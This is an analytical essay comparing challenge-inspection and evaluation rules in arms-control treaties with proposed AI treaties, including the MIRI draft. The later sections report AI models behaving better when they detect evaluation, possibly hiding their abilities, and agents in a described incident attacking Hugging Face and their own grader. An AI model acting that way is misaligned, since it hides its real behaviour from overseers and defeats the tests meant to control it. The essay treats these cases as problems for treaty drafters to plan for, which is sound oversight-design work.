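Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a request is enough to start an inspection. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is complete and begins to assemble a team. The 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes 31 votes, three quarters of all members. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision.

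Under the test-ban treaty, the 51-member Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 members vote for it; otherwise, preparations stop. According to the American government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, negotiators called this a "green-light" procedure and the one in the chemical convention a "red-light" procedure.

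Suppose a request splits both councils in roughly the same proportions, about half the members abstain, and neither the accuser nor the accused has a seat on either council.

| Council | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical convention (41) | 12 | 9 | 20 | Inspection goes ahead, with opponents 22 votes short of stopping it |
| Test ban (51) | 15 | 11 | 25 | No inspection, with supporters 15 votes short |

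The chemical inspection would go ahead even with 2 votes in favour, 30 against and 9 abstentions, while the test-ban inspection would fail with 29 in favour, none against and 22 abstentions. The effect of abstentions matters because abstaining is often the safest choice for a small state that trades with both sides and can't check the evidence itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with abuse of inspection requests mainly after the inspection. Once the inspectors have reported, the Executive Council reviews whether the requesting state misused its right, and can consider making it pay some of the costs. That seems reasonable if a mistaken inspection causes a few days of disruption, but less so if the inspectors could leave with a rival's most valuable secrets.

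The test ban's default reverses once inspectors are in the country. They report within 25 days of the Council's approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes within 72 hours to end it. If the inspectors recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two thirds of the Council object. However, the inspectors need approval from a majority of the Council to drill for radioactive samples or stay longer than 60 days. A test-ban inspection is therefore hard to start and fairly hard to cut short. ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomatic history, notes that the treaty had not entered into force two decades after its adoption. The Council therefore could not yet apply any of these rules.

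### How negotiators arrived at 30 votes

Rebecca Johnson followed the test-ban talks in Geneva for a group of British non-governmental organisations. In *Unfinished Business* (2009), she recounts that the United States wanted quick inspections because some evidence of an underground explosion, such as aftershocks and escaping xenon gas, soon disappears. China, India and Pakistan wanted compulsory consultation, followed by a vote in favour, before any inspection. Israel also wanted a two-thirds vote in favour because it worried that its neighbours would keep demanding inspections of its nuclear facility at Dimona. Iran, by contrast, proposed a red-light rule for the first phase of an inspection, but only for requests that relied on the treaty's own monitoring network.

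By 1996 the five recognised nuclear powers were meeting weekly to try to settle the hardest issues, according to the Acronym Institute. In May Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, proposed that launching an inspection should need a simple majority in favour, or 26 votes. The American delegation said it could accept this, but China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said China could not, because an inspection was a matter of substance and should need at least two thirds, or 34 votes. China feared that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council.

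Britain, France and Russia signalled that they would accept three fifths, which rounds up to 31 votes. The United States at first refused to go above a simple majority, but it didn't want China to follow India in rejecting the treaty. In direct talks, the United States and China settled on 30, halfway between a simple majority (26) and two thirds (34). This was the only substantive change to the draft that Ramaker had presented as final in June. Both governments had treated a difference of a few votes as grounds for abandoning the treaty, although nobody could have shown that requiring 30 votes would lead to more violations being caught than requiring 34.

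The negotiators also disagreed about what evidence could support a request. The United States wanted to use any information, including its own intelligence. China and Pakistan, which both said they had been victims of false American intelligence, wanted to exclude national technical means altogether. The final text allows technical information that a state has obtained in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", a phrase the negotiators understood to rule out espionage.

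### Managed access

Managed access is a compromise between letting inspectors look wherever they like, which few states would accept, and letting the host declare everything inside secret, which would make a right of entry of little use. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, but it may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for listed chemicals. It may also have inspectors choose a random share of the buildings to enter instead of entering them all.

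The host must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. This puts the burden of proof on the host, but an innocent host can usually meet it. The inspectors' report then assesses how well the host cooperated.

The timetable limits how long the host can stall:

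| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours of arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours of arrival | The team reaches the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours of arrival | The team gets access inside |
| 84 hours | The longest the inspection may last without the host's consent |

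The 108 hours include up to 72 hours for a dispute over the site's boundary. If the two sides still disagree then, the host's boundary applies, but it must contain the whole area the accuser named. Inspectors get access much sooner to plants the state has already declared.

Several countries have run trial inspections. Drawing on a workshop of experts, Tucker (2002) reports in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that, in Britain's experience, some form of access is possible at even the most sensitive buildings. When hosts were too helpful, inspectors suspected that somebody was steering them.

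Managed access would need different rules at a data centre. If the host may log off its computers, it can hide what the inspectors came to see. If it also has up to five days between learning of the inspection and admitting the inspectors, it can erase every record of what its chips were doing. Removing the chips would be harder. A site with 10,000 H100s, at eight to a server, would have to load 1,250 heavy servers onto lorries while traffic is being recorded. A challenge inspection could therefore establish quite reliably that an undeclared data centre exists, which is already a violation under the MIRI draft, but it probably couldn't establish what the data centre had trained.

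### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

No state requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first five years, according to Tucker, and there is no public record of a request since. The voting rule can't have stopped them, because the Council has never had a request to vote on. States did have suspicions. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

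States may avoid requesting inspections because the drawbacks for the accuser are too great. Tucker lists political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. A state requesting an inspection has to explain the basis for its concern, which may show the accused how the accuser got its information.

The inspection might also be inconclusive. Inspectors have only 84 hours, including time for sleep, and Tucker thinks they are unlikely to find anything as clear as filled chemical shells and more likely to find discrepancies that suggest a violation. An accuser could therefore expose its sources and get only an ambiguous report, which the accused would present as an acquittal.

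States also have less confrontational options. They can ask each other for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or use the OPCW's procedures for investigating an alleged chemical attack. OPCW investigators can deploy in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), and in some investigations they examine only whether anyone used chemical weapons, without accusing a particular state. But these investigations don't help against a hidden stockpile that nobody has used.

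Deterrence doesn't fully explain why states haven't requested challenge inspections. The inspections may have deterred some violations, but they didn't deter Syria, whose forces carried out chemical attacks after it joined the Convention in 2013, according to OPCW investigators.

The lack of a request for a challenge inspection is also hardest to explain in Syria's case. On 14 April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack in Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead. An inspection would have been a better way to find out whether the sites held chemical weapons. But the coalition was probably trying to punish and deter the Syrian government, which an inspection would not have done.

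The consequences for the accuser seem the most convincing explanation for the lack of requests, and they probably become more serious with time. When no one has made a request for decades, the first one becomes a very serious accusation. Some officials warned in 2002 that the provision would lose credibility if states continued not to use it. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this by requiring each side to request a few inspections every year, so that a request would no longer amount to an accusation.

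### North Korea and Iran

The IAEA can request an inspection without waiting for one state to accuse another. It can ask for a special inspection when the information it gets from a state, including from routine visits, isn't enough for it to do its job. If the state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the matter essential and urgent and require access.

Scher and colleagues mention North Korea as an example of intelligence from member states leading to a special inspection request. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggested that it had done so several times, so it might well have had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite images showed two apparent waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that could have settled the question.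 The IAEA asked for access in February 1993, and its Board backed the request and gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June, but the inspectors never got into the two sites.

The request still turned a technical discrepancy into an open refusal, which the Board reported to the UN Security Council that April. But no voting rule could have secured access for the inspectors. Access depended on what other states were willing to do about the refusal, and in 1993 they chose to negotiate.

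The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a time limit for disputes over access to undeclared sites. If the IAEA asked for access and Iran's explanations or alternatives didn't satisfy it, the two had 14 days to agree. A Joint Commission then had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 days to do it, for a total of 24 days. The decision needed votes from five of the commission's eight members, which were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

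This was a green-light rule, but neither Iran nor Iran, Russia and China together could block a decision that the other five supported. The safeguard depended on who belonged to the commission. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the remaining Western members had only four votes and would have needed Russia or China. (Refusing access could also have led to the return of UN sanctions under a separate clause.)

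Critics objected that Iran could clean up a site in 24 days. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. That is true, but it doesn't help inspectors detect non-nuclear work such as testing explosives. For AI, 24 days would be far too long. The 23-day training run from the earlier example could start on the day of the request and finish before the inspectors got in. The operator could then copy the model elsewhere and wipe the disks.

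### The veto in the MIRI draft

Article X.3 of the MIRI draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities". Any party may request one, or the Executive Council may propose one based on the Technical Body's analysis. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The host state then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

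Some of these rules are stricter than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to 108 hours before inspectors get access and exempts staff and their private cars from searches. Searching them at the gate makes sense for AI because a finished model can fit on a pocket-sized drive, but it won't stop anyone from sending the model over a network.

Scher and colleagues say they modelled the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they quote its right to request an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 states agree to stop it, but their MIRI draft reverses this default and requires everyone on the Council to agree before an inspection can start. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's.

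Article X does not require an accused member to stand aside, and such a rule would not work well with two members. If only the accused stood aside, the accuser would decide alone, and if both did, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, nobody would be left to vote. A two-member council therefore can't judge neutrally between its members, so drafters have to choose between an automatic inspection and a veto.

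The Council also has no deadline for deciding whether to call for an inspection. The 24 hours start only once it calls for one, so an accused member can hold off an inspection as effectively by asking for more information as by voting no. The accused member can prepare in the meantime, because it sits on the body that examines the evidence. The chemical convention handles this better by letting the accuser keep the exact location secret until 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.

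Both the accusing state and the accused state must also approve the inspectors. The Technical Body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors. The approval requirement would be harmless if states approved the names on these lists in advance, but if they approve each team separately, the accused state gets a second veto.

"Credible information" could also cause disputes, because the MIRI draft doesn't define it. The test-ban negotiators spent more than two years arguing about whether a state could rely on its own satellites. The draft counts cyber and signals intelligence among national technical means, which is closer to what China objected to then. Under a consensus rule, the accused state can say that it doesn't find the information credible.

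The veto may be needed to get both governments to sign, given how hard China bargained over a few votes in 1996. Both states might also prefer to let inspectors in rather than use it, because if China blocked an American request without a good reason, the United States could block the next Chinese one. The threat of retaliation could work for ordinary suspicions, but it is least likely to work when a state is hiding something that it values more than future inspections of its rival.

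### National verification as a remedy

Article X.4 has the United States and China each run their own verification effort, using their intelligence services and all the information the Technical Body holds. Scher and colleagues believe that both governments would insist on reaching their own conclusions. The draft also forbids states from interfering with each other's satellites and sensors, and it protects whistleblowers. None of these measures requires the consent of the accused in each case.

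China's chip register and factory records make it harder to hide a data centre, because an American analyst who could compare them with satellite images would have a much better chance of noticing a mismatch. But Article X.4 gives no right to enter a site that China hasn't declared. If China blocks the inspection, the analyst has no way to test the suspicion raised by the mismatch.

The United States could then turn to Article XII, which worryingly lets a single party take Protective Actions, up to military strikes, without the Council's prior approval. Outside emergencies, milder measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, but the draft doesn't list a challenge inspection among them. So although the accused party can veto an inspection, it has no veto over an air strike. Scher and colleagues hope that disputes will move quickly enough for states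 to wait for a ruling before they act, but the Council may never rule, because it decides by consensus and the accused party sits on it.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version on the website of the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has less of this problem. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and approves a challenge inspection by majority. Eight votes are enough, so neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone. The access deadline and the annual limit on inspections are the same in both versions, but the earlier one has no equivalent of Article X.4.

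The November draft gives each of the two powers more information but removes its chance to outvote the other. Under the earlier version, an unwilling great power could in principle be inspected, while the November draft relies on that power's consent. Abstentions could still defeat a request under the earlier version, since seven votes in favour and eight abstentions would not be enough.

A two-member council would work better if each member could carry out a fixed number of inspections in the other's territory each year without a vote. In 1996, China said it feared being outnumbered by a bloc of other states, but that problem doesn't arise when two states have equal rights. The annual limit already protects both from harassment, so a veto seems useful only for keeping inspectors away from a particular site.

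### What twenty inspections a year can find

Article X.3 caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each party's territory, unless the Council changes the number by consensus. Whether 20 is enough depends mostly on how many sites look suspicious. American and Soviet negotiators argued about a similar annual quota for nuclear test inspections between 1958 and 1963.

Suppose there are 200 equally suspect sites and one of them is a hidden data centre. If inspectors choose 20 different sites at random, and always recognise the data centre when they see it, their chance of finding it is:

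20 / 200 = 10%

If the operator can move the chips between years, inspectors have to start again each time. With a 10% chance of finding the chips each year, their chance of finding them at least once in five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A training run takes weeks, so it could finish long before inspectors found the chips.

Intelligence helps by shortening the list of sites to inspect. If it leaves n sites, where n is at least 20, and the right one is among them with probability q, then 20 inspections succeed with probability q × 20/n.

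| Sites on the shortlist | Chance that the hidden site is on it | Chance that 20 inspections find it |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 90% | 36% |
| 40 | 90% | 45% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% |

Even imperfect intelligence helps far more than extra inspections. Without it, inspectors would need 90 visits a year to match the 45% in the third row. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, cheating was unattractive only if the monitor caught at least 44% of failed attempts, so the third row would barely be enough and random visits would fall far short.

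The list of suspect sites grows quickly as the hidden data centre gets smaller. A big country could have 10,000 buildings that look from above like a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. Twenty random inspections would then have a 0.2% chance of finding the data centre.

Spreading the work over several sites makes random inspections more likely to find one. With five hidden sites among the 200, 20 random inspections in a single year have about a 41% chance of finding at least one. But each site is smaller, so satellites are less likely to spot it, and losing one may not end the violator's project.

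All these figures assume that the inspections take place. A guilty state with a veto would block the visit to the site it was hiding. If it allowed the other 19, it would reveal which site that was, so it would be wiser to block several innocent ones too. If it blocked five of the 20, the accuser would know that those five deserved a closer look but, under the MIRI draft, still couldn't send inspectors to any of them.

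## Obligations triggered by model evaluations

Inspectors with access to a data centre can count its chips and perhaps work out how long they ran. But someone has to test a model trained there to learn whether it could help a person make a biological weapon. An agreement can attach obligations to the result of such a test in two ways.

A danger trigger lets developers train a model until a test shows that it has a specified dangerous capability, after which they must stop or add safeguards. A safety condition lets them train it only if tests or other evidence show that it is acceptably safe. The two rules lead to different outcomes only when the evidence is unclear. Training then continues under a danger trigger, because the regulator hasn't proved danger, but stops under a safety condition, because the developer hasn't proved safety.

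Scholefield and colleagues describe supporters of each approach. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove a model dangerous, so he wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as is common in other high-risk industries. Ideally, developers would prove they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that this isn't possible in practice. Applied strictly, their condition would currently amount to a ban. Righetti's approach, by contrast, might let training continue during a careful trial, which could take months.

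### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

AI companies used evaluation triggers before anyone proposed them for a treaty. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that linked extra safeguards to tests for dangerous capabilities. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers recommended "if-then commitments" in the journal *Science*. As *Time* explained, these commitments take effect if somebody finds "red-line capabilities" in an advanced AI system.

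In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below that level.

Under these voluntary commitments, each company set its own threshold and made the final judgement about its own models. There was no procedure for settling a disagreement between a company and an outside tester. Anthropic's policy still requires additional safeguards when models reach specified thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, though such pledges can lapse if rivals don't match them.

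### What would trigger a pause under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give the final judgement to public AI Safety Institutes. The institutes would also set a compute threshold, which they could revise or supplement with other measures. The lowest thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A badly chosen threshold would do less harm under this treaty than under a ban, because a model that crosses it only has to undergo audits.

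Those audits have three parts. The institutes or other public bodies would test the model, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and internal risk management. The security audit matters because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, and a later order to pause would not affect the stolen copy. The institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has kept risks below a set level.

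Model tests would take place during development, at intervals the institutes approve. The recommendations don't specify whether training continues during the tests. On the earlier assumptions, a training run in a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 10²⁶ FLOP about every 12 days. If the institute tested the model after every 10²⁶ FLOP and each test took three weeks, the developer would pass the second test point before the first results arrived. Requiring developers to pause training during each test would solve this, but it would make slow tests very expensive for them.

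A finding of "unacceptable risk" triggers a pause, whether the risk comes from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use. Scholefield and colleagues don't define "unacceptable" and leave the judgement to the institutes, which makes the trigger flexible but hard to predict. The judgement is also difficult to make, because the treaty calls for institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and the UK's institute has stated that evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

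The original *Time* article was more specific. States would halt potentially unsafe training when AI came "too close to loss of control", but a developer could continue with a general-purpose model if it showed that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year. The later ambiguity may have come from this combination of a danger trigger and a safety condition.

A risk of 0.002% a year is one in 50,000. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is no higher than this, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation without a loss of control. (When nothing has gone wrong, the number of trials required is roughly three divided by the risk.) Running a thousand copies for 150 years would not be equivalent, because copies of a model share the same flaws. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and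 valves, but AI developers have no comparable method, so a numerical safety condition would depend mostly on expert opinion.

It is also unclear which country's institute would judge a model. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, and would have to recognise each other's results. In that case, American officials would judge American models, and China would have to trust their verdict. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The recommendations include no procedure for when two institutes disagree.

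They also do not specify what ends a pause. If development may resume only when an institute is convinced that the model is safe, the developer bears the burden of proof. If the pause lasts only as long as the institute can defend its original finding, the institute bears it. Either rule would need an exemption for safety fixes, since making a model safer may require further training.

### How the MIRI draft uses test results

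The MIRI draft relies mainly on compute limits, but Article IV.2(e) adds a danger trigger for permitted training runs above 10²² FLOP. During training, the Technical Body may ask for saved copies of the model. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Technical Body can order a pause until it deems the run safe to continue. The burden of proof therefore shifts during a dispute, because signs of danger are enough to stop the run but it can resume only once it is judged safe.

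"Worrisome" is a low standard, which suits a pause that only delays an honest developer. The order can also cover a whole class of training runs, so an alarming result at one company could stop similar work everywhere. Scher and colleagues don't include a deadline for the review, so a developer could wait indefinitely for a decision.

The United States could also, apparently, use its Council veto to block a pause on an American run. If it accepted the pause, China could use its own veto to stop training from resuming. Neither government could be sure of ending a pause, so each would have a reason to resist even a brief one. A better rule would let the Technical Body impose a short pause that neither state could veto, and require it to justify any extension by a fixed date.

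A permitted run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP would take little more than a day at a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Examiners who asked for a copy of the model on the first morning would probably still be testing it when training ended. The Technical Body could deal with this by approving such runs only in stages, but Article IV doesn't require it to.

Article XIII lets the Technical Body evaluate models whose developers declared their training and stayed within the limits, and use the results when considering whether those limits should change. If a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, the Technical Body could propose a lower limit for everybody, which could create new obligations for developers who had nothing to do with the model.

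Article XIII allows the Technical Body to require tests but doesn't oblige it to, so no tests are required by default. The article covers models trained or adapted under the agreement, but doesn't explicitly include the larger models that predate it. Those may be the most informative to test, since the results could reveal a danger that no permitted model yet has.

Article XIII also conflicts with Article X. Under Article XIII, states would get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed, and might receive only a summary of the results, but Article X entitles the United States and China to all the Technical Body's information. Drafters would have to decide which article takes precedence, because detailed results from a test of cyberattack skills could be useful to a rival's intelligence service.

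### Evaluators inside the company

A scheduled test gives outsiders a brief look at a model that the developer has had time to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for more continuous scrutiny by teams of independent evaluators, who would work inside each leading AI company with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

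The proposal also includes checkpoints. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that these would activate when a model demonstrated specified dangerous capabilities. This is a danger trigger, but embedded evaluators could test whether the model had crossed the agreed thresholds, and they would have much better evidence than an outside examiner. They might notice that engineers had tested the model with weak prompts, or that its behaviour in everyday work didn't match its test results.

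Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction but thought the details needed work (The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with evaluators by November 2026 and that a voluntary White House accord called for similar steps.

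These arrangements show that companies can accept close observation, but not that an evaluator could stop a training run against a company's wishes. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it. Under a treaty, evaluators would need the right to stay, a way to report directly to the regulator, and protection from dismissal by the company they are watching. Evaluators from a rival state would also raise the secrecy problem that limits other inspections.

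Amodei's second essay proposes five principles for legislation, including testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. A sceptical account, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), reports that Anthropic waits 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

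This waiting period begins without any finding of danger, so it would apply even if the tests missed a problem. But the company may proceed once the period ends unless the agency acts in time to extend it. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a paused run stays paused until the Technical Body approves it. It might work better to combine an automatic wait for every new model with a longer pause when an evaluator finds something specific.

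Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator that nobody has ensured will behave well. His objection applies equally to the safety institutes in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Giving outside experts the right to see the evidence and developers the right to appeal could limit the damage from a biased regulator, but an appeal shouldn't automatically restart training.

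In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi questions whether good operational practice and moderate caution can make such risks acceptable at all. If they can't, a checkpoint may show that a company's model has reached a dangerous capability without showing how to make the model safe. An agreement should then let the pause continue for as long as necessary.

### Chinese rules begin with public services

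According to Zhao, China's binding rules apply mainly when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The company may have to complete some security assessments and filings before launch, and other duties continue afterwards. Regulators can also inspect the service's training data and algorithms.

A public launch is a much clearer trigger than a dangerous capability, because anyone can see it without testing the model. But a company can train and use a powerful model internally without launching it. Zhao adds that releasing a model's parameters for others to download may not clearly count as a public service. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while being evaluated, so a rule limited to public services would probably not have covered them.

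Chinese guidance goes further than the binding rules. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves, and recommends that developers check safety during training. The framework doesn't give independent evaluators a legal right to continuing access. American law didn't require Amodei's arrangement when he proposed it either, so both countries would need new legal powers before they could accept a treaty requiring tests of unreleased models.

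### What current tests can and cannot establish

A trigger is useful only if evaluators can tell when a model has reached it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using at the time.

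A treaty might require a pause when a model's time horizon reaches 40 hours, but METR's tasks might show only that the model had passed 16 hours, not whether it had reached 20 or 60. A danger trigger, which requires proof that the model has reached the limit, would probably let training continue. A safety condition, which requires proof that the model is below the limit, would stop every model above 16 hours, including those well below 40. Drafters should set triggers within the range that tests can measure, and specify that a result at the top of that range counts as crossing the limit until better tests are available.

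Models can also recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. Later models may well be better at this.

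Recognising a test can affect a model's result even if the model doesn't cheat. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding information from users, when their written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation. A test of behaviour may therefore make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

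Righetti argues that a model that can't perform a dangerous task in a test is likely to be safe in that respect, whereas one that can isn't necessarily dangerous. The first inference is weaker if the model may be hiding its abilities. In that case, examiners should be able to train a copy of the model on the task to see whether the ability appears, which requires access to the model's parameters. If there are signs that the model recognised the test, a treaty should also treat a reassuring result as inconclusive and specify what happens next.

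Amodei describes how the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to break into the system that graded their performance. An agreement that relies on test results therefore has to protect the grader from the model, for instance by running the grader on a separate computer and having a second team check the records. Tests of dangerous capabilities also need strong containment, or they could cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent.

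### A test that misses one dangerous model in five

Take 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. A test misses 20% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |

A flag is good evidence for a pause, since 64% of flagged models are dangerous. A negative result is reassuring but doesn't prove a model is safe, because 2.3% of the models that pass are still dangerous. If a missed violation does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, then under the earlier formula any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous should be stopped, which includes models that pass this test.

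If a negative result permits training and ends other oversight, all 20 missed models go ahead. If training remains subject to the other checks, inspectors, compute limits and embedded evaluators may still catch some of them. If these checks catch 70% of the missed models and never flag a harmless one, six dangerous models remain. They make up 0.7% of the models that continue, which is below the 1% limit.

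That calculation assumes that the other checks fail for different reasons than the test. If 10 of the 20 missed models behave well whenever they recognise that someone is watching, the evaluators may miss all 10. The other checks then catch only seven of the remaining 10, and 13 dangerous models continue, or about 1.5%. The checks should therefore include at least one that does not depend on the model's behaviour, such as counting chips or measuring their power use.

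Running the test three times would reduce the number of missed models from 20 to about one if each miss were pure chance, but a model that hides the same ability every time would pass all three tests.

Chance errors create a different problem when a negative result permits training, because a developer can keep submitting versions until one passes. A company that submitted five versions of a dangerous model would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one through, if the errors were independent. The agreement should require developers to register every version before testing. A flag on one version should also count against closely related versions until the developer explains why the results differ.

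## Clauses that waive, suspend or restore obligations

A treaty's rules for inspections and tests can be good and still have no effect if another clause delays them, exempts certain sites or lets a state withdraw. In an extreme example, states adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and thirty years later nobody can request an inspection under it.

### Forty-four vetoes

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it (Article XIV). These are the members of the Conference on Disarmament that took part in its 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to the IAEA. The list covers the states with the technical base for a bomb, but any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone by not ratifying it.

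In September 2026, the test ban treaty still lacked nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga had just become the 179th state to ratify, but its ratification is not one of those required.

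A rule like this is likely to fail even when almost everyone is willing. If each of the 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would do so is:

0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10%

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states ratify it. If each state independently had a 99% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so would be only 64%. Real decisions aren't independent, and this may lower the chance further, since Pakistan is unlikely to ratify before India.

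The treaty can't enter into force until every listed state ratifies it. States that have ratified can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they can't remove a state from the list, and they can use the amendment procedure only after the treaty enters into force.

The effect on inspections became clear in February 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing to run the treaty, stated that its sensors had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. The sensors can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's denial. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, notes that American analysts could have misread a large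 conventional explosion, or an experiment of a kind the treaty permits.

JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) explains that if the treaty had been in force, an inspection team could have looked for evidence near the epicentre. The United States could have requested an inspection, but it would have needed 30 votes on the Executive Council to get one. The United States and China are both among the nine states whose ratification the treaty still needs, so each helps to block the procedure that might have settled their dispute. Neither could bring the treaty into force alone, and American support is weakening. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, reports that the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the treaty in a UN General Assembly committee in 2025.

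The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's sensors can operate before the treaty enters into force because a host state only has to agree to a station on its territory. By February 2026, the treaty's organisation had certified 307 of 337 planned facilities. An unwilling state can be inspected only if it has a legal duty to accept inspection. Drafters of an AI agreement could likewise start the voluntary parts, such as chip registers and shared sensors, before the rest takes effect.

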